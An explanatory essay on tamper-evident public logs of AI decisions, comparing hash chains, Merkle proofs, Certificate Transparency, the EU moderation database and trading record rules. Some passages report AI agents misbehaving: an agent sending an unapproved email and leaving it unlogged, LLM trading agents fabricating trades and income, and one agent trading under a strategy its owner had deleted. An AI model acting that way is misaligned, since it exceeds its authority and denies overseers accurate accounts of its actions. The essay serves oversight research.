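# Public tamper-proof records of AI decisions: accountability, privacy and strategic exploitation

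## What a tamper-proof public record is and what it can prove

A tamper-proof public record of AI decisions is a log in which an organisation enters what its AI systems decided or did. Anyone can read the entries and detect later changes to them. The idea comes from public blockchains and from Certificate Transparency, a set of public logs that list websites' security certificates. Its appeal is accountability. If a bank's model turns someone down for a loan, the applicant, a journalist or a court could check what happened without relying on the bank's word. The objections are that rivals and attackers can use the log to study the system, that the log may hold personal data which people have a right to have deleted, and that it preserves mistakes.

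Suppose a bank's scoring model refuses Ana a loan of 12,000 euros, and the same morning an AI agent at an investment fund sells shares in a shipping company. The log's entry for each decision, called its decision record, could hold any of the following.

| Part of the entry | Loan refusal | Trade |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | Income, debts, repayment history | Prices, news, the fund's holdings |
| Model version | The scoring model in use that day | The agent's model and tools |
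| Rule or policy | Refuse any score below 600 | Sell at most 50,000 shares a day |
| Human approval | None | A trader approved the daily limit |
| Action | Refusal | Order to sell 40,000 shares |
| Effect | Ana gets a letter and no loan | The market takes 38,500 shares |
| Stated reasoning | "Debts too high for income" | The agent's own account of why it sold |

Leaving out a small detail can make an entry useless. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) points out that one draft internet standard requires agents' logs to name the action but doesn't require details such as the recipient of an email. A log that followed this draft could show that the fund's agent placed a sell order, but not for how many shares.

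People disagree most about whether the record should include an AI's stated reasoning. Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026) deliberately leave it out of *Agent Flight Recorder*, a design for logging the steps of AI agents. They argue that reasoning text varies between model providers and versions, that it raises privacy and intellectual property problems, and that the provider's contract may forbid customers to log it.

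### Hashes and hash chains

A hash is a short fixed-length fingerprint of data. SHA-256, a common hash function, turns any input, whether one word or a whole loan file, into 32 bytes. The same input always gives the same 32 bytes, and changing one digit of Ana's income gives a completely different result. Everything that follows assumes that nobody can find two different inputs with the same hash.

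In a hash chain, each entry's hash also covers the hash before it. Slightly simplified, the formula that Shaw (2026), in *No Decision Without a Record*, gives is

h<sub>i</sub> = SHA-256(h<sub>i−1</sub> ‖ e<sub>i</sub>)

where e<sub>i</sub> is the i-th entry and ‖ means joining two pieces of data end to end. If the bank edits entry 3, then h<sub>3</sub> comes out differently, which changes h<sub>4</sub>, and so on to the end. Anyone who recomputes the chain finds the break.

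A chain can't expose a change to its last entry, because there is no later entry to reveal it. When Bindschaedler and colleagues edited a log of 10,000 entries at ten different positions, the chain exposed every edit except the one in the last entry. Chains are also awkward for proving that they contain a particular entry. To show Ana that her refusal is in the chain, the bank would have to show her every later entry, and those entries record other people's loans.

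### Merkle trees and inclusion proofs

A Merkle tree solves the second problem. The operator hashes each entry, then hashes the results in pairs, then hashes those in pairs, until one value remains, the root. With eight entries the tree looks like this:

```
                    root
            /                 \
        h1234                 h5678
       /     \               /     \
     h12     h34           h56     h78
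    /  \    /  \          /  \    /  \
   h1  h2  h3  h4        h5  h6  h7  h8
```

Suppose Ana's refusal is entry 3 and she already has the root. The bank gives her the entry and an inclusion proof, which consists of the hashes h4, h12 and h5678. She hashes the entry to get h3, then combines h3 with h4 to get h34. She combines h12 with h34 to get h1234, then combines that with h5678 to calculate the root. If the result matches the root she already has, the log contains her entry exactly as she has it. She can check this without seeing any of the other seven entries.

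Doubling the number of entries in the log adds only one hash to the proof. A log of about a million decisions (20 doublings) therefore needs a proof of 20 hashes of 32 bytes each, or 640 bytes, roughly the size of a hundred words of plain text. *Right to History* (Zhang, 2026) built and tested such a log for agents on personal computers. Its proofs matched this arithmetic, with 10 hashes (320 bytes) at 1,000 entries and 14 hashes (448 bytes) at 10,000.

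Laurie, Messeri and Stradling, in *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0*, define a related proof, called a consistency proof, which lets outsiders check that a log is append-only, meaning that today's log is yesterday's log with new entries added at the end. If the log above had four entries yesterday, a reader who kept the old root (h1234) needs only h5678 to compute the new root. If the bank had changed any of the first four entries overnight, no such proof would work.

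### Catching a change, and why the root must leave the building

Suppose someone at the bank changes entry 3 from "refused" to "withdrawn by applicant". That changes h3, and with it h34, h1234 and the root. Combining the altered entry with Ana's three hashes no longer produces the root she kept. Zhang tested this by logging five actions, then bypassing the logging software to alter the third directly in the database. The inclusion proof then failed against the original root.

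All of this depends on someone outside the bank having the original root. An operator who controls the storage can change the entry, rebuild the tree and present a new root that matches it. *AuditWeave* (2026), a design for audit trails in data work, explicitly excludes this attack from its guarantee, as does Zhang. An operator could also keep two versions of the log, one for the regulator and one for customers, each of which passes every check on its own.

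Anchoring addresses both problems. The operator regularly publishes the root somewhere it cannot rewrite, such as a public blockchain. When Bindschaedler and colleagues split a log into two conflicting versions at ten different points, their checks caught all ten splits with anchoring and none without it. Entries newer than the last anchor can still be rewritten. A bank that anchors every hour can therefore revise up to an hour of decisions without detection, and more if it delays an anchor and nobody is checking.

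Few AI agents have any of this yet. *Auditable Agents* (2026) surveyed existing approaches and found only two with tamper-evident or cryptographically protected records.

### Three properties behind the word "immutable"

People often call these logs immutable, which is confusing because the word can mean three things: that readers can detect changes (tamper-evidence), that everyone can see the entries (publicity) or that the entries never go away (permanence). A log can have some of these properties without the others, although a public blockchain usually has all three. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's privacy regulators, distinguishes them in its *Guidelines 02/2025 on processing of personal data through blockchain technologies* (2026). The guidelines use "tamperproof" to mean only that someone can detect any update or removal. They list transparency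 separately and note that a blockchain may restrict public access.

A log can be public, permanent or tamper-evident without being the other two. A web page listing a bank's loan refusals is public, but the bank can secretly edit it or take it down. An internal loan database that the bank never purges is permanent, but the public can't see it and an administrator could alter a record without leaving a trace.

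The least obvious case is a record that is only tamper-evident. *aiAuthZ* (2026), a permission system for AI agents, comes close to this. It wipes the encrypted contents of old entries once a retention period ends. The chain can still be verified because its hashes cover fingerprints of the contents, not the encrypted text. However, the system keeps a record of each decision and its outcome. According to *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026), an operator who wants to delete whole entries can either keep the Merkle roots and the proofs for the deleted records or accept that nobody can check the part of the log before a cut-off.

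So most of the trouble that critics foresee comes from publicity and permanence, and a designer can have tamper-evidence with much less of either.

### Four choices in designing a log

Anyone who sets up a log has to decide what goes in it, who may read it and when, and how long it lasts. Arguments for and against transparency often treat these as one decision.

The record can contain anything from every row of the table above to only a hash. It can be open to everyone, only to a regulator or appointed auditor (supervisory access), or only to the person the decision concerns. Different readers can also see different content, which is called selective disclosure. For example, the public might see a root, the auditor the full file, and Ana her own entry with its proof.

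Delaying disclosure could protect the fund but would do little for Ana. The fund may not mind publishing its sale after three months, when rivals can no longer profit from knowing about it. Ana's debts are about as private then as they were on the day of the decision. The law also sets a minimum time for keeping some records. Zhang notes that the EU AI Act requires operators to keep the logs of high-risk systems for at least six months, a minimum far shorter than the lifetime of a blockchain.

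### What the log cannot show

Ana can use an anchored root to prove that the bank had recorded her refusal by a certain date, with these inputs and under this rule, and that the entry has not changed since. If the bank gives a court a different story two years later, she can use the log to contradict it. This is useful, but people tend to assume that such a log proves more.

The entry may be false. If the bank's system read Ana's income as 2,100 euros when it was 21,000, the hash protects the wrong number just as it would the right one. *An Architecture for Trustworthy and Transparent Digital Supply Chains* (Birkholz, Delignat-Lavaud and colleagues, 2026), an internet standard for logging signed claims about products such as software, acknowledges that registering a statement proves only that its issuer produced it.

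A record can also pass its check when entries are missing. Shaw describes an agent that issues a 450-dollar refund just before the database crashes and loses its last few seconds of writes. After the restart the chain still verifies, because losing the latest entries only shortens it. In an experiment with a database that confirmed entries before saving them to disk, crashes erased the records of seven decisions that clients had already received, at least one in each of five runs, and every chain still passed its check. A system can prevent this kind of loss by saving each decision before answering. Shaw's main system does this, and it lost none of the decisions it returned in 70 runs with 13 kinds of injected fault, including crashes, though all the runs were on one laptop. It did record some decisions that reached the client too late or not at all, so an entry doesn't prove that the action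 took place.

Deliberate omission is harder to deal with, as Zhao shows in a short proof. In one scenario, an agent sends two approved emails and logs both. In another, it also sends a third, unapproved email and doesn't log it. The logs are identical, so anyone who reads only the log must reach the same verdict in both scenarios and can never soundly confirm that the agent had approval for everything it sent. Signatures, chains and anchors don't help, because the third email was never added to the tree.

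A second record written by someone else does help. Zhao reports an experiment with 28 planted omissions and fabrications. A hash chain over the log kept by the agent's own software flagged none of them, while a log kept outside that software flagged all 28. Outside logs seem to be rare. *Hearsay* (2026) audited sixteen agent frameworks and found that in every one, only the software running the agent wrote the record.

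A stock exchange keeps its own record of the fund's sale, which an auditor can compare with the log, but only Ana and the bank know that the bank refused her. She could demand an inclusion proof for the refusal, but only if she knows that the log exists and thinks to ask.

Finally, the log doesn't show why the system decided as it did. Any reason the model gives is another of its outputs, and the log preserves the wording without showing that the reason describes what produced the decision. Similarly, a recorded approval shows that someone clicked, but, as Zhao observes, it can't show what that person understood.

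### Three positions

Some people want operators to publish every decision in full. Others want complete records that only regulators and appointed auditors can read. A third group would publish only commitments, which are values that bind the operator to the data without revealing it, and would open individual entries when a dispute requires it.

They disagree partly about whether outsiders find things that supervisors miss. If outsiders don't, there is little reason to show the public Ana's file, even with her name removed. They also disagree about whether visibility invites exploitation, by traders who act ahead of the fund or by applicants who learn what raises their scores. Finally, they disagree about whether a permanent log is compatible with the rights to deletion and correction, which Ana would want to use if the bank had her income wrong.

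## The case for publishing every decision

The first argument for publishing the bank's log is that more people can check it. If only a regulator can read the log, Ana has to hope that someone there decides the bank is worth checking. If the log is public, her lawyer, a newspaper, a rival bank or a statistics student can check it without asking anyone, and some of them will think of questions that the regulator didn't.

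Regulators also fail, sometimes because they are short of staff, have come to see things the way the banks do (regulatory capture), or have been told to stop by a new government. If the log is sealed, outsiders can't distinguish a regulator that found nothing from one that never looked. A public log lets them point to the entries the regulator ignored.

Publication also gives everyone the same facts, so the bank can't give the regulator one account of its decisions and its customers another. Ana can compare her refusal with the bank's other decisions, which she couldn't do from her own file alone. If the log shows that the bank approved most people with her income and debts who lived in other parts of town, she may have a case.

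Publishing every decision may also make operators behave better, even when nobody checks, because they know that anyone could. Louis Brandeis, later a US Supreme Court justice, made this argument about bankers in 1913. He called electric light "the most efficient policeman" and wanted bankers to disclose their commissions to investors.

Hardly anyone proposes to publish Ana's whole file, and the projects closest to this position all publish something narrower. The European Commission runs a public database of content moderation decisions, without personal data. Some blockchain developers want records that are more open and more permanent. In *ERC-8004*, De Rossi, Crapis and Ellis (2025) proposed public registries on the Ethereum blockchain where AI agents from different organisations could find and assess each other. A later draft, Ethereum's *ERC-8004*, says that "all reputation signals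 are public good" and counts it as a benefit that nobody can delete the links and hashes on the blockchain. Zhang uses the techniques of public logs but argues for a narrower right, that people should have a complete record of what agents did on their own computers.

### Public registries for AI agents

Suppose the fund's agent wants to buy a freight forecast from an agent it has never dealt with. ERC-8004 gives it three public lists to consult. The Identity Registry assigns each agent a number and a link to a file describing what it offers and how to contact it. The Reputation Registry holds scores from clients. The Validation Registry records independent checks, such as someone rerunning the job. Most of the detail stays off the blockchain, which holds mainly scores, links and hashes.

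None of these lists records decisions. The seller's forecasts and the steps it took to produce them never reach the blockchain. A critic on the *ERC-8004* discussion thread called the standard "fundamentally a registry for service endpoints", meaning a list of addresses for contacting software. The Validation Registry would come closest to recording decisions, because a request for a check can include a hash of the job's inputs and outputs. But Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, found no confirmed deployment of it on the main networks by May 2026.

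Xiong and colleagues collected every event in the other two registries on three blockchains (Ethereum, BNB Smart Chain and Base) from the launch in January 2026 to 13 May. People had registered 173,473 agents, most of them placeholders. Only 3% of the agents on Ethereum, 4% on BNB Smart Chain and 15% on Base had a valid file that listed at least one service, and more than half of the agents on Ethereum had no link to a file. *Agent-to-Agent Finance* (2026) cites a second study, by Mafrur and Khusumanegara, that also found many registrations and little activity.

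The reputation scores are in worse shape. There were about 155,000 of them, and on each blockchain at least 98.7% came with neither a proof of payment nor a link to a task. Anyone except the agent's owner or operator can leave a score, for a median fee of about 5 cents on Ethereum and less than half a cent on the other two. Because the contract's built-in summary is a plain average, one score can be enough to ruin an agent. If an agent has n scores averaging m, an attacker who wants the average to be t submits a score of

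v = (n + 1)t − nm

The agent with the most ratings had 1,552 scores averaging 99.9. A single score of about −155,000 would bring its average to zero, and the contract accepts positive or negative scores of up to 10<sup>38</sup>. The later draft mentioned above limited scores to between 0 and 100 and required the agent to authorise each reviewer, but the deployed version does neither. The designers expect readers to filter out untrustworthy reviewers, but the services that would rate reviewers don't exist yet.

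Some manipulation seems to be happening already. Xiong and colleagues traced where reviewers' accounts got their first money and found that 59% to 91% of reviewers, depending on the blockchain, shared a source with others. Sharing a source doesn't prove that a few people were posing as many, since strangers can withdraw money from the same exchange, but reviewers in the largest groups also reused the same scores and tags. Without the suspect reviews, 87% of the rated agents on Base would have no score.

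Six researchers were able to expose the problem without asking for permission because the scores and the payments behind them were public. This is good evidence that public records help outsiders find problems, but it does little to support the rest of the case for publicity. Most of these records are still worthless, even though they are about as public and permanent as records can be.

### Certificate Transparency

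Certificate Transparency, the system of public logs for website certificates, has a much better record. When a browser connects to a bank's website, it relies on a certificate from a company called a certificate authority to confirm that the site belongs to the bank. But almost any authority can issue a certificate for almost any site. In 2011 a hacker broke into DigiNotar, a Dutch authority, and created a false certificate for Google that someone used to spy on people in Iran. DigiNotar had known about the break-in for weeks and had not disclosed it. The fraud came to light because an Iranian user got a browser warning.

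With Certificate Transparency, an authority that wants browsers to accept a new certificate first sends it to several public logs. Each log's operator returns a signed timestamp, a promise to add the certificate to the log's Merkle tree within a fixed time, usually a day. The website presents these timestamps with its certificate. Chrome, Safari and other major browsers reject new certificates that lack them. Anyone can download the logs and search for certificates in their own name. Zhang explains that outsiders can also compare the roots they have received to catch a log that shows different histories to different people.

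In September 2015 Google found a logged certificate for google.com that it had never requested. Symantec, then one of the largest certificate authorities, had issued it. Symantec said that employees had created it during a test, fired them, and reported 23 test certificates in all. Google's engineers then found more after searching the logs for a few minutes. Symantec looked again and found another 164 for real domains, plus 2,458 for domains that nobody had registered. In response, Google required Symantec to log every new certificate from June 2016.

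In January 2017 Andrew Ayer, an independent researcher, found more than a hundred further improper certificates from Symantec and its partners in the logs. Google investigated and announced that Chrome would gradually stop trusting Symantec's existing certificates. Symantec disputed the scale of the problem but sold its certificate business to a competitor, DigiCert, that year. Chrome completed the phase-out in 2018.

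The Symantec case is strong evidence for public logs. The company's own first count was far too low, outsiders used public data to show this, and the company faced consequences. However, certificates are unusually well suited to public logging. Each certificate names its site, and Google knows which certificates it requested, so it can spot a bad one from the log alone. Ana could read the bank's entry about her and still not know whether the refusal was wrong. Certificates also contain little private information. And browsers can enforce the system by rejecting unlogged certificates and no longer trusting authorities that misbehave. Only a regulator or a court has that kind of power over a bank's loan decisions.

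### The EU's database of moderation decisions

The European Commission's *DSA Transparency Database* is the closest thing to a public log of automated decisions about people. Under the Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's law on online services, a platform that removes or restricts someone's content must send that person a "statement of reasons". The platform must also send a copy, without personal data, to the database, which the Commission launched in September 2023.

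In early September 2026 the database's front page reported 3.80 billion statements from 367 platforms over the previous 180 days, or about 21 million a day. Platforms had labelled 43% of the decisions as fully automated. Two of the three most common kinds of violation concerned unsafe products and consumer information, so many of these decisions concern shop listings rather than political speech.

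The European Commission's *API and Schema* sets out what platforms must enter. The table compares these requirements with the parts of a decision record from the previous section.

| Part of a decision record | What the database holds |
|---|---|
| Inputs | A written account of the facts, but not the post itself |
| Model version | No field for this |
| Rule or policy | The law or the platform's own term that the content broke |
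| Human approval | Whether the decision was fully, partly or not automated |
| Action | Removal, demotion, account suspension and so on |
| Effect | The countries where it applies and the start date |
| Stated reasoning | Up to 2,000 characters on why the content broke the rule |

Platforms must also give the type of content, the date the user posted it, the category of violation, what prompted the decision (such as a complaint) and whether software detected the content.

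The law makes platforms responsible for removing personal data, and the Commission also checks for it and invites readers to report any they find. Under the European Commission's *Data Retention Policy* (2024), each statement is searchable for 180 days and available for bulk download for 540 days. After that the Commission moves the files to an internal archive, and the public dashboard keeps totals for five years. The public database is therefore not permanent, and it isn't really tamper-evident either. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, each file comes with a hash for checking the download, but the Commission publishes both the file and the hash, and it warns that its quality checks may change the contents. An outsider would need to have kept an old copy to notice a change.

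Researchers started auditing the database almost immediately. *The DSA Transparency Database* (2023) covered all 353 million statements that eight large social media platforms submitted in the first 100 days. *Automated Transparency* (Kaushal, 2024) analysed 131 million statements from November 2023 and concluded that the database's structure left platforms a lot of discretion over what to disclose.

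In *When Transparency Falls Short*, Tessa, Shahi and colleagues (2026) used the database to look for the special measures that several platforms had described in their official risk reports for the June 2024 European Parliament elections. They compared 1.58 billion statements by the same eight platforms from before the vote, from the weeks between the vote and the choice of a Commission president, and from the months after. They found no meaningful change in how the platforms moderated, but couldn't tell whether the platforms had done nothing special or the database's format had hidden what they did.

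The most revealing test so far compares the database with the platforms' other disclosures. The DSA also requires platforms to publish periodic reports with total numbers of moderation actions, and the Commission standardised these reports from July 2025. Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci (2026), in *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms*, checked the first standardised reports against 630 million statements from the second half of 2025. The two counts should match for actions that platforms took on their own initiative under their own terms.

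| Platform | Statements in the database (millions) | Actions in the platform's own report (millions) |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 183.87 | 171.81 |
| Instagram | 53.09 | 55.92 |
| Pinterest | 168.57 | 184.34 |
| TikTok | 169.18 | 258.69 |
| YouTube (ads) | 48.98 | 48.25 |
| YouTube | 0.17 | 29.95 |
| Snapchat | 0.69 | 19.79 |
| LinkedIn | 0.15 | 4.01 |
| X | None | 20.87 |

Different counting rules may explain some of these gaps, but it's hard to see how they could explain YouTube's factor of about 176. Snapchat's gap was in the other direction. For user complaints about illegal content, the database had 1.76 million actions and Snapchat's report had 2,961.

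The law requires platforms to submit statements "without undue delay", but their timing also varied. LinkedIn usually submitted them on the day of the decision, while X had a median delay of 31 days and submitted nothing on 52 days of the half-year.

The database's automation labels are especially unreliable, which makes it harder to use for studying AI. Facebook and Instagram described extensive automated moderation in their own reports but labelled no statements as fully automated. X labelled nearly all its decisions as not automated, even though it made many of them almost instantly after the user posted. If platforms still label decisions this way, the true automated share is probably higher than the 43% shown on the database's front page.

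Even an honest statement wouldn't let a reader judge whether the platform was right, because it doesn't include the post. *Characterizing Bluesky Content Moderation Service* (2026) lists this among the shortcomings that limit research with the database, and instead studies Bluesky, a social network whose moderation is openly visible. *Record Sufficiency* (2026) checked the database's format and 25 real statements against ten questions about what a decision record should preserve. It found that the format doesn't record what the platform claims about the content separately from the rule and the penalty. It doesn't call this a defect, since the database has to exclude personal data and exists to give an overview of a huge number of decisions. That seems fair, but it also means that the database is good for finding odd patterns and bad for checking whether one person got a fair decision.

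### What a trading ledger leaves out

The moderation database depends on platforms to fill it in, but a public blockchain records trades as they happen, so it should be a better test of what publicity can do. In *What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production*, Barton, Constantakis and colleagues (2026) describe two fleets of AI trading agents that their lab, DX Research Group, built and ran. In the first, users gave real money to 3,505 agents, which traded 12 joke cryptocurrencies on the Base blockchain for 21 days. About every five minutes, each agent's language model had to choose whether to buy, sell or watch.

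The lab counted 7.5 million model calls and about 300,000 actions on the blockchain, so roughly 96% of the calls produced no entry on the public ledger. Many of these were presumably decisions to wait, which can matter as much as trades. If an owner's savings collapse over a week and the agent doesn't sell, the ledger won't show that it considered selling and decided against it.

The ledger also doesn't record why an agent traded. An earlier paper on the same fleet, *Operating-Layer Controls for Onchain Language-Model Agents Under Real Capital* (2026), lists what comes between a user's wishes and a trade, including the user's settings, the software that turns them into a prompt, the model call, the policy checks and the contract that holds the money. Only the contract is on the blockchain. The table shows which of the first fleet's results an outsider could have obtained from the ledger.

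| Finding | Evidence needed |
|---|---|
| 1,544 agents bought the same token within one hour | Public trades |
| 16.2% of agents made a profit | Public trades and deposits |
| At the lowest activity setting, insistent instructions raised trading only from 1.51% to 3.95% of model calls | Private settings, instructions and call logs |
| Owners who wrote concrete, numeric instructions made a profit 4.2 times as often as the median | Private instructions, matched to public trades |
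| Fabrication affected 13.3% of trades at first and 6.1% three weeks later | The model's private output |

The first finding is impressive because it shows herd behaviour among software, which could affect a whole market, and because anyone could have found it. But someone who wants to know who is to blame for a loss needs the last three rows.

The second fleet is stronger evidence for the same point. It ran from June to August 2026, mostly with pretend money at live prices from Hyperliquid, a blockchain-based exchange, so most of its trades never appeared on any public ledger. One agent opened 31 of its 32 positions under a strategy that its owner had deleted, and was still citing that strategy three weeks later. On a public ledger, those positions would have looked like ordinary trades. Barton and colleagues also found that agents chose the third-ranked coin on a list of top gainers 1.75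 times as often as the fourth-ranked one, because the software displayed only the top three. Nobody could work that out from the trades without knowing what was on the list and where it stopped.

A supporter of full publication can reply that operators should publish the prompts and settings too. Here the settings and strategies belong to thousands of users, and the raw data from the second fleet contains user identifiers, so the lab has released only summaries. Outsiders therefore have to trust the lab on the most interesting results. This isn't ideal, especially since the lab has retracted three earlier findings, one of which came from a timestamp error.

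The model's written reasoning would be the least useful thing to add to a public ledger. Agents in the second fleet claimed to have earned a type of income the simulated exchange never paid. The lab's rule is to rely on reconstructed trades and never on what an agent wrote about its results. This counts in favour of public ledgers, which at least record the trades accurately.

### Do public records get read, and do operators fill them in honestly?

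The evidence mostly supports the view that public records need only a few readers. Ayer found the later Symantec certificates as an outsider, three researchers checked 630 million moderation statements, and software does most of the daily reading of certificate logs. This is the usual reply to critics of publication, who often point out that hardly anyone reads these records and that no human will ever look at most of the 3.8 billion moderation statements.

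But the few people who read the logs can be slow to notice problems. Between February 2024 and August 2025 Fina, a Croatian certificate authority, issued 12 certificates for 1.1.1.1, the address of a widely used internet service run by Cloudflare, without Cloudflare's permission. The certificates were in the public logs for up to a year and a half before someone pointed them out in September 2025. Cloudflare sells alerts about this kind of problem, and it admitted that its own monitoring had missed them. If a security company can overlook bad entries about itself, Ana can't count on a stranger to notice hers. Researchers might find that the bank treats her neighbourhood badly, but they have little reason to look into one refusal.

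Reading the records must also have consequences. Trujillo and colleagues found that many of the problems researchers had reported earlier in platforms' statements remained in the second half of 2025, which suggests that the prospect of being checked isn't enough to change behaviour. Browser makers could destroy Symantec's business, while a researcher who catches LinkedIn in a discrepancy can only publish a paper. It would be a misreading of Brandeis to expect much from publicity without enforcement.

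The other common objection is that operators will record what suits them, and they clearly have room to do so. LinkedIn and Pinterest, for example, report content that breaks both the law and their own rules only as a breach of their rules, so counts of illegal posts based on their reports are too low. Snapchat was the only platform that systematically used the optional field for marking such content as illegal too.

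One reply is that publicity makes selective reporting easier to catch, because anyone can compare the record with other sources. Trujillo and colleagues found the gaps in the table above this way. A gap means that at least one of the two numbers is wrong or that they measure different things. Finding out which would require the platform's internal data.

A better reply is to copy the browsers and make unrecorded decisions ineffective. A law could say that a loan refusal doesn't count on Ana's credit history unless the bank proves that it logged the refusal. Blockchain trades already work this way, since they take effect only when they are recorded on the ledger. This only works when a decision needs someone else's cooperation to take effect. Nobody else has to cooperate for a platform to quietly show a post to fewer people, or for a bank to never offer Ana its cheaper loan.

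## The case for full records that only supervisors can read

Ana's bank could show a regulator the full record, including her income and debts, her exact score, the data the model learned from, and the loans it made to her neighbours. Publishing all that would expose people who had only applied for a loan, which the bank can avoid by letting only supervisors see the record.

A regulator can also make the bank answer questions. It can demand the training data, interview whoever set the cut-off at 600, and fine the bank if it lies. A statistician who finds an odd pattern in a public log can write to the bank, but the bank may ignore the letter. Trujillo and colleagues had no way to make YouTube explain the gap between its two counts of moderation decisions.

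In *Algorithmic Decision-Making Based on Machine Learning from Big Data*, the philosopher Paul de Laat (2017) arrives at this position after first assuming that everyone should be able to see everything about an algorithmic decision. He considers four possible reasons to give up that assumption. Publishing the data exposes private information, publishing the model helps people game it, rivals can copy what they see, and many models are so hard to interpret that publishing them wouldn't explain much.

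The first three problems shrink a lot if only an oversight body reads the material. The fourth remains, because a regulator will find a complicated model about as hard to understand as anyone else. De Laat therefore also wants organisations to prefer models that people can understand, even if those models are less accurate.

De Laat doesn't think every algorithm needs this treatment. If a hotel learns that a ranking rewards clean rooms, it will clean its rooms, which is what guests want. But a credit model uses signs that only predict repayment, such as how someone uses a credit card, and people can change those signs without becoming more likely to repay. De Laat limits the conclusion to "at least presently" and was writing about datasets and models more than logs of single decisions, but a decision record that includes Ana's inputs raises the same problems.

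Cobbe, Lee and Singh (2021) argue in *Reviewable Automated Decision-Making* that explanations of a model often give regulators too little information about the process around it, which starts before a decision and continues after it. In Ana's case, a regulator might want to know who chose the cut-off, whether anyone tested it on people like her, and what the bank did with earlier complaints.

### What EU regulators can see of automated trading

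Financial regulators have worked this way for years. MiFID II, the EU's main law on investment firms, has applied since January 2018, and its Article 17 (*Algorithmic trading*) covers trading by software. The European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA), which coordinates national regulators, counts trading as algorithmic if software sets any detail of an order other than where to send it, even if a person approves the order first (*Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU*, 2026). The fund's agent would therefore count if it trades through a firm the law covers.

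Under Article 17, the regulator can require a firm to describe its strategies, trading limits, controls and tests, and can ask for more information at any time. A firm that uses high-frequency techniques must also store accurate, time-ordered records of every order it places, including those it cancels, and hand them over on request. Other firms have a more general duty to keep order records. ESMA's *Record-keeping obligations of HFT firms* (2017) describes the two duties as separate.

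The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017), a technical standard known as RTS 6, gives the details. If the firm traded at high frequency, RTS 6 and Article 17 would require it to keep the following records of the fund's sale.

| Part of a decision record | What the firm must keep or be able to show |
|---|---|
| Inputs | No record of the prices or news the algorithm used |
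| Model version | A code for the responsible algorithm, and a log of material software changes |
| Rule or policy | Limits on prices, order sizes and positions, set before the algorithm goes live |
| Human approval | Who made and who approved each material software change |
| Action | Every order, recorded immediately after the firm submits it |
| Effect | Executed and cancelled orders |
| Stated reasoning | Nothing for individual orders |

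The firm keeps the order records for five years. It must also review its algorithms every year and write a report, which its senior management has to approve.

The EU relies on copies held elsewhere to catch firms that leave orders out of their own records. Firms report completed transactions to the regulator by the end of the next working day (European Commission, 2016). Order records stay with the firm and the exchange or other venue, which must both keep them for five years in case the regulator asks for them. The exchange's copy, which involves no cryptography, may be the best feature of the system.

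A case from May 2022 shows what regulators can do with this access. A Citigroup trader in London meant to sell $58 million of shares but accidentally created a basket worth $444 billion. The bank's controls blocked $255 billion and passed the other $189 billion to an algorithm, which sold $1.4 billion of shares before the trader cancelled the order. Share prices fell sharply across Europe, especially in the Nordic countries.

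Anyone watching the market could see the fall. Two British regulators, working under the UK's version of the EU rules, found out what had happened inside the bank and published their findings two years later, when they fined Citigroup £61.6 million. They found, among other things, that the trader had overridden a pop-up containing 711 warnings, only the first 18 of which were visible without scrolling. A public record of trades would not include this. The case also shows that private records can lead to a detailed public account, although here the regulators decided what went into it.

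After the crash, ESMA and national regulators checked firms' controls across the EU. ESMA reports that most firms had built controls into their trading, but that practices differed and weren't always robust. It published guidance in February 2026, almost four years after the crash.

According to the same guidance, even good order records don't always let supervisors tell which strategy caused disorderly trading when a firm runs many algorithms at once. The law never defined "strategy", so one firm may count its trading across many instruments and markets as one strategy while another claims to have thousands.

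AI makes this harder, because a model may change through many small recalibrations until it behaves differently from the one the firm tested. RTS 6 requires a log of material changes, but a firm could decide that each small adjustment was immaterial. ESMA now tells firms to watch for this and to consider a new test after changes such as retraining a model.

### When supervisors don't look

Access to records helps only if supervisors use it properly, and Bernard Madoff's investment fraud is a well-known case where they did not. Between 1992 and 2008, the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) received six substantive complaints about Madoff's business and carried out three examinations and two investigations. Its staff could have asked an outside clearing house whether the trades existed, but the SEC's inspector general found in 2009 that they had never properly checked the trades with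 a third party.

One complaint came from Harry Markopolos, a financial analyst who had no access to Madoff's books. He looked at the investors' returns and concluded that Madoff's strategy couldn't have produced them. So outsiders sometimes find things that supervisors miss, even with far less information. Better records at Madoff's firm wouldn't have helped much, since the firm was already forging its records and the examiners weren't checking them.

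A partial remedy would be to record what supervisors do as well. The law could require a regulator to publish how often it asked each bank for decision records and how many it read. This wouldn't expose Ana's file, but it wouldn't have caught Madoff either, because the SEC investigated him several times and did it badly.

### The fight over trading source code

In December 2015 the US Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) proposed rules called Regulation Automated Trading (Regulation AT). According to the CFTC's *Regulation Automated Trading; Withdrawal* (2020), the rules would have required more automated traders to register, set the risk controls they needed, and let the CFTC obtain their source code without a subpoena.

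Exchanges, trade associations and others sent 54 comment letters, many of them opposing this. After a public meeting the following June, the CFTC received 19 more, all of which raised concerns. In November 2016 it published a softer version, under which the commissioners themselves would have to approve any request for code. Mondaq's *CFTC Revises Reg AT Proposal* reports that the CFTC's chair, Timothy Massad, called this a significant departure from normal practice, since staff usually needed neither a subpoena nor a vote to see records that registered firms had to keep.

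J. Christopher Giancarlo, a commissioner who voted against the revised proposal, thought this didn't solve the problem. The *Statement of Dissent by Commissioner J. Christopher Giancarlo* (2016) notes that the CFTC could already get source code with a subpoena, which also needed a vote of the commissioners. The new procedure would therefore be no faster, but firms would lose the chance to challenge a subpoena's scope and timing before handing anything over. In Mondaq's *FIA Rejects CFTC Proposal on Access to Source Code*, the chief executive of the Futures Industry Association, a trade group, makes a similar complaint, arguing that source code deserves the same legal protection as other intellectual property.

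Giancarlo also worried about theft. Hackers had recently taken 21.5 million personnel records from the US government, and a former employee of a banking regulator had left with thousands of files on two thumb drives and couldn't find the drives when the agency asked for them. A regulator holding the code of many trading firms would be a more attractive target than any single firm. Giancarlo suggested that the CFTC could add a promise, missing from the proposal, to read code only at the owner's premises or on computers without an internet connection, and to return it afterwards.

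The proposal also made firms that traded with outside vendors' software responsible for producing code they didn't have. Vendors had already said they wouldn't hand it over.

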